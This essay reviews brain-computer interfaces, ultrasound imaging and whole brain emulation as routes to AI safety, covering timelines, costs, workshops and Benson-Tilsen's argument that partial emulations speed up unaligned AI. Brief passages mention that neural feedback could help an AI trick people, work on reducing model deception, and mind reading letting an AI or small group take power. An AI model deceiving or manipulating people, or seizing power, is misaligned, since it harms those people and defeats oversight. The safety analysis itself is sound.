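Brain implants have advanced since the EA Forum exchange at about the pace Cvitkovic expected. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved a pivotal trial of its implant, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell it (Dent, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, November 26, 2026). By then, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The implant picks up brain activity linked to intended movements, and software turns it into computer commands.

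The device is still investigational, and the company hasn't said when the trial will end. In 2004, a patient first controlled an artificial hand through an array of electrodes in the cortex. Twenty-two years later, this kind of implant is still not in ordinary medical use. Cvitkovic's 30-year average would put adoption at about 2034. The medical market also doesn't encourage companies to build what alignment would need, because moving a cursor or decoding speech takes at most a few thousand channels in a well-chosen part of the brain.

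Ultrasound is closer to what Cvitkovic had in mind. *Cause Area* names it as a candidate for helping AI safety within 10 to 20 years and says prototypes had ten times the spatial resolution, temporal resolution and sensitivity of functional MRI. Ultrasound can detect brain activity because active neurons draw in more blood, which reflects the sound. But the skull is still a serious obstacle, as the former BCI researcher argued. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a company post, says the best recent results came from people or animals with part of the skull removed.

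In June 2026, Aleph published what it called the first 3D image of its kind made through an intact human skull. The company put tiny gas bubbles into a person's bloodstream for four minutes and located each one much more precisely than ordinary ultrasound could, which let it map the blood vessels in detail. This is progress on the barrier that Cvitkovic said ultrasound would get around. But the image shows blood vessels, not neural activity. Aleph wants to measure changes in blood flow without bubbles, which gives a weaker signal and means it can't sharpen the image by locating individual bubbles.

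Investors are funding several neurotechnology companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October for an ultrasound BCI that needs no surgery. Merge Labs, which is working on much higher-bandwidth interfaces, raised $252 million in seed funding, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Its scientific co-founders include Norman and Tyson Aflalo, both of whom commented on a draft of Cvitkovic's 2022 report. They now have far more money than the report asked for, but they are spending it on a company that has to develop products.

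### Whether AI could speed up the work

AI has progressed much faster than these devices. By late 2026 it was doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, and AGI could plausibly arrive before 2032, the earliest date in Cvitkovic's estimate for AI safety. The timing objection is therefore stronger than when he published the report, unless AI also greatly speeds up neurotechnology.

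OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI will accelerate Merge's bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering, and that OpenAI will work with the company on scientific models. This is an investor's plan, not a measured result. Aleph's more specific idea is to train models on raw ultrasound data. A standard probe receives terabytes of data per hour, and the usual software keeps only about 0.1% of it. If the discarded data contain a usable signal of brain activity, better software could find it without a better sensor.

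There is already good evidence that machine learning speeds up the analysis. Urai and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it had greatly sped up tracing neurons through microscope images, although the work was still laborious. That helps researchers use recordings they already have. It is much less clear how far AI can shorten patient recruitment or the wait to see whether an implant still works after several years. A LessWrong writer who wants to build much denser implants guessed that Merge's technology was at least a decade away even with massive help from AI, and 30 years away without it. Even with that speedup, the technology would probably arrive too late for anyone who expects AGI within a few years.

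One reader of the workshop write-up concluded instead that it might be better to build AI tools for neurotechnology research first and do the research later, when it would be more efficient. Waiting makes sense for tasks that AI can do quickly, such as writing analysis software, but less sense for human trials, because a better model next year can't make up for a year in which nobody enrolled patients.

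### Separate people and money

In another comment, Norman accepted that the next generation of BCIs might come too late, depending on when AGI arrives, but thought they were probably still worth developing for alignment because the work mostly uses different funding and expertise. Cvitkovic had made the same point about talent in the 2022 report.

The argument is stronger for people than for money. Cvitkovic estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year on non-drug neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, nearly all of it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. But he was asking for part of the budget of a philanthropic funder that also supports AI safety, so money granted to a neurotechnology project could have gone to other alignment research. The two groups of workers may also increasingly overlap, since companies like Aleph and Merge need machine learning researchers as well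 as neuroscientists.

If neurotechnology draws on separate resources, less is lost if it arrives late, but a late tool still wouldn't help align the first AGI. The argument works best for projects worth funding for medical reasons anyway, with alignment as a possible extra benefit. It is much weaker for a project justified mainly by AI safety, because that project has to produce something before AGI arrives.

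## Later brain-based routes to safety and the case that they do harm

Other groups have proposed using the brain to make AI safer, often in ways that resemble Cvitkovic's ideas, but the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage science, published reports on two workshops about brain emulation and AI safety, and neither report mentions him. The software company AE Studio thanked 15 outside readers of its December 2023 alignment agenda, including Byrnes but not Cvitkovic.

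These projects could do harm even if they are never finished, which is a harder problem than late delivery. Knowledge of the brain might also help people build more powerful AI.

### The case for emulating people

In May 2023, the Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire because many people had come to expect AGI sooner. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) starts from the same idea as Cvitkovic's 2022 report, that a copy of a person's brain would already have human values. Such copies could help people oversee AGI and keep up with it.

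The plan depends on AGI not arriving extremely soon, on a concerted effort being able to speed up emulation a lot, and on the speedup not creating serious new risks. The participants didn't agree on when emulation would arrive. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome thought a human upload might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Another group wanted to include glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and expected a complete model to take 50 years.

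A second workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024, drew about 60 people. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports these estimates:

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation of a human brain | $2–4 billion | About 10 years of research, and 5 to construct the first emulation |
| Rougher model of a human, trained on brain recordings and behavior | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
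| Rougher model of a mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| AI that borrows mechanisms of human empathy and cooperation | $1 million to start | 3 years |

Rao calls these ballpark figures, and they are inconsistent with each other. The working group on rougher models estimated 20 years for comprehensive human modeling, almost three times the figure in the comparison.

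Even a successful emulation might not stay safe. Maria Avramidou of Oxford told the workshop that emulations' values could drift as they copied themselves and adapted to a new environment. She wanted people to shape that environment in advance. An emulated person would also have far more power than the original, and people don't always handle power well.

### How close emulation is

Making an emulation involves two mostly separate jobs. Researchers have to scan a particular brain to produce a connectome, a map of how its neurons connect. They also have to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time.

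Mapping has gone much better. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system made by HHMI Janelia, Google and others. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and engineers soon had a model built from it playing the video game Doom, though this doesn't show that the model behaves like a fly. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a plan by Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, to make the method available across biology.

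Mapping a mammal's brain is a much bigger job than mapping a fly's. The McGovern Institute writes that the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and that researchers expect the mouse's to take another 10 to 15. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing errors would add $7–21 billion. Because proofreading would cost at least 23 times as much as imaging, better AI could greatly reduce the total.

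It would help less with the microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, starts from a rate of 80 microscope-years per mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it with electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that cheaper optical microscopes can resolve it, might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion, if someone can combine the best sample preparation with much faster optics. Even this optimistic figure is 40 times McIntyre's.

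Working out the rules is the more uncertain job. Scientists have known how the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* are wired for nearly four decades, but still can't emulate the animal faithfully. The best current simulation reproduces basic movement, but its connections are fixed, so it can't learn. Emulation may fall short partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated.

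Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They consider data the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They think faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The memo quotes Schons's optimistic guess that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

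The memo's author broadly agrees and expects AGI well before then. AGI would speed up the work, but growing neurons, testing on mice and scanning a person would still take about a year. Running the resulting emulation would cost $20,000–$80,000 an hour, far more than hiring the person who was scanned. The author made many of these rough calculations with the AI model Claude, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. An emulation that costs this much and arrives after AGI can't do much of the early safety work that the Foresight participants had in mind.

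### Programs that need less than a whole brain

AE Studio started by putting profits from its consulting business into building BCIs, which it hoped would make people more capable and so better able to solve problems such as alignment. Berg (2023), in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, presents the company's revised plan to expand its direct work on alignment because AGI seemed closer. This change was a concession to the timing objection.

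The agenda still included reinforcement learning from neural feedback, which would use brain signals to help an AI learn what a person wants. A reader worried about wireheading, and the company conceded that better information about people's reactions could also help an AI trick them. It argued that a self-funded company with good intentions would develop BCIs more safely than large technology companies. Another reader replied that most of the risk would come from the wider economy, where an interface's effects depend on its bandwidth and noise rather than its maker's motives. I think the second reader was mostly right, because a careful company can delay a product or restrict its first uses, but it can't control how others use the method afterward.

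AE Studio's later work uses ideas about the brain but doesn't require a brain scanner. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* lists a paper on "self-other overlap", training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways to make it less likely to deceive them. AE Studio now looks for alignment methods that also make models more capable, because developers will keep such methods as they improve their systems. However, a successful method would also speed up AI development.

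Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues set out a broader plan in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They collected proposals from white papers, blog posts and short talks, described many of them as embryonic, and assessed eight routes, starting with the most concrete.

The first is to model the brain's sensory systems and copy whatever makes them hard to fool. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* gives the example of a photo of a chihuahua that an AI system labels a microwave after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. Larger datasets and more computing power haven't fixed this weakness.

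Two other routes involve simulating whole animals or people. Researchers could train a model on brain activity and behavior and give it a virtual body, or build a detailed biological simulation from a connectome and recordings. Mineault and colleagues think solving everything through detailed simulation is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently.

The remaining five borrow more selectively:

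- fine-tuning AI on brain data
- inferring the goals that shape the brain's learning
- training AI through stages modeled on evolution
- scaling up existing models of human reasoning
- using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems

These routes avoid the cost of copying a brain, but researchers might leave out a detail that matters for safety. The roadmap therefore recommends working at several levels at once. It also warns against copying people wholesale, because humans wage war and favor their own groups. It prefers methods that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

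That preference is hard to apply in practice. McCay (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which Short and colleagues used EEG patterns to adjust a language model's attention to different pieces of text, which improved its performance. The result is an early sign that brain data can be useful to AI. But better performance isn't the same as better values, and the result would also interest a developer with no concern for safety.

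### Why partial emulations could be dangerous

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who attended the 2024 workshop for MIRI, argues that emulation research does net harm by default. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, Benson-Tilsen accepts that a true human emulation would be worth its risks. Such a person could think faster, improve their own mind and perhaps prevent a disaster with AGI. The danger comes from the research needed to get there:

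1. A useful emulation must reproduce nearly everything important about a human mind, including how it learns over days and months.
2. Researchers will make progress gradually, because some parts of the brain are much harder to measure than others.
3. They will therefore produce partial emulations first. These capture something that makes people intelligent, such as the long-term behavior of a neuron, without capturing a person.
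4. AI developers can take those pieces, or the tools for making them, and fill the gaps with machine learning.
5. The resulting AI would be more capable, but it would have no particular reason to share human values.

By this reasoning, solving from 5% to 95% of the problem makes things worse, and most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

Benson-Tilsen considers several ways to avoid this problem. A secret project could keep its partial results from AI companies, but it would have to prevent leaks through years of difficult work by many people. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but they would still have invented tools that could copy a useful piece of cortex. They could also leave out learning and emulate only fast electrical activity, but the emulated person would last about a minute, which Benson-Tilsen thinks would be roughly as useful as a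 modern language model.

Filling the gaps with machine learning also weakens the original case for emulation, because it is easier to find some algorithm that makes the program work than to find the one people use. The resulting program could resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become steadily less human as it learned.

One commenter proposed emulating flies, mice and small primates first, because a mouse emulation would be easy to check and very unlikely to become a runaway superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen answered that someone else could enlarge the mouse cortex and train it. The commenter also doubted that leaks would matter when AI companies were already improving their models so quickly. But the plan assumes that an emulated person could do something important that existing AI can't. Benson-Tilsen replied that, if so, some of that ability would be running on a computer before the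 emulation was finished.

Another commenter suggested using many short-lived copies, each handing work to others. Benson-Tilsen was quite skeptical that copies lasting two or even 30 minutes could do enough. He found five to ten hours more plausible and thought a month would probably be enough. A copy that lasts a month has to learn, so using one doesn't avoid the dangerous part of the research.

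### The exception for connectomes

Byrnes agreed with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but he defended mapping the brain's wiring. He divides the brain into a learning system, mainly the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" that produces innate drives such as the desire for company. Developers could use the cortex's learning algorithm to build AGI without knowing why people feel compassion, so they have little reason to study that question, and safety researchers will have to do it themselves.

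He thinks a whole-brain connectome would add little to what is already known about the cortex. Thousands of studies describe its cells and connections, and a connectome is a snapshot that doesn't show how an animal learns something new. A connectome would be more useful for the steering system, which consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Scientists carefully characterize only about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate the job would take centuries. Scientists could use a connectome to choose which groups to study first.

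Benson-Tilsen was unsure about connectomics and admitted having little expertise in neuroscience, but doubted the benefit would be large. Any project trying to emulate a human would map the cortex too. Benson-Tilsen also suspected that research on drives is safe partly because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, and that researchers can't understand what values are without facing those questions. Benson-Tilsen worried about funders as well, who have often backed supposedly safe work that accelerated AI. Byrnes thought this history justified skepticism, but that people should still judge each proposal.

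They also disagreed about how much delay in AI development to give up for a better chance of solving alignment. In an example with illustrative numbers, Benson-Tilsen wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause by two years to gain a 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thought a long halt to basic AI research was extremely unlikely, so he put more weight on preparing for AGI. Benson-Tilsen also thought AGI was more likely than not to be over 20 years away, which is hard to reconcile with AI progress in 2026. If AGI comes much sooner, emulation research has less time to either help or do harm.

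### Mind reading and control

Some brain tools could be dangerous even if they taught AI developers nothing. One LessWrong post urged people not to build mind-reading technology, in response to Conduit, a company collecting data to turn thoughts into text. The post argued that dictators would gain the most. People who oppose a dictator have to hide their doubts until enough of them can act together, and a ruler who could detect those doubts could stop a revolt before it started. Officials who quietly protect people from a brutal government would also be exposed.

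One commenter thought lie detection was probably good, though they were very unsure, and general mind reading was probably bad. They argued that detailed access to thoughts would make it easier to manipulate people, which could help either an AI or a small group take power. Another commenter wanted to test the intentions of candidates for powerful positions. Someone asked why people already in power would agree to this, since they could refuse on grounds of national security or use a device they had rigged.

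The distinction between lie detection and mind reading offers less protection than it seems to. Cvitkovic proposes testing buyers of AI hardware on their commitment not to build dangerous systems. A device that could measure this reliably could probably also show a government whether an official was loyal. Much would depend on who chose the questions and whether people could refuse. Current devices may be far from this, because reading words that someone is trying to communicate is much easier than detecting what they want to hide.

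McCay raises a different problem of control, which he and Michael Bain call the "neural democratisation of AI". Better neurotechnology could give scientists better models of the brain, which AI researchers could use to build systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford to develop frontier AI, and governments would have more developers to regulate. Benson-Tilsen worries mainly that brain research will bring dangerous AI sooner, whereas this hypothesis concerns how many people will be able to build it. McCay leaves open whether safer, brain-inspired designs would make up for the increase in developers.

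In his 2022 report, Cvitkovic had already warned of two of these dangers: AI might use brain devices to influence people, and neurotechnology might speed up AI capabilities. The later critics developed the second warning much further by explaining how a project could cause that harm long before it produced any benefit.

### Whether brain knowledge helps safety more than capabilities

The historical record doesn't settle this. Benson-Tilsen has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough. The Transmitter article on safe AI credits neuroscience with more influence, saying it inspired convolutional networks, which process images in stages like the visual system, and reinforcement learning. Both made AI more capable. Neuroscience has also inspired ways to interpret models and defend them against misleading inputs, but these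 have affected AI much less so far.

Experiments could give better evidence than history. Researchers already have detailed maps of pieces of mouse cortex. If AI teams used these maps to build systems that learn from less data, Benson-Tilsen's argument would be much stronger, and publishing a larger map would look riskier. If capable teams tried seriously and gained nothing, that would support Byrnes's claim that more wiring data adds little to capabilities, though a more complete map could still lead to a breakthrough later.

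The safety claim needs its own test. Researchers could identify circuits behind compassion or social bonding in animals, build a similar reward into an artificial agent, and see whether, in situations new to it, the agent treated others better than an equally capable one trained by ordinary methods. So far the case for studying these circuits depends on Byrnes's theory of how the brain works, and nobody has shown that an AI built on that theory would behave well.
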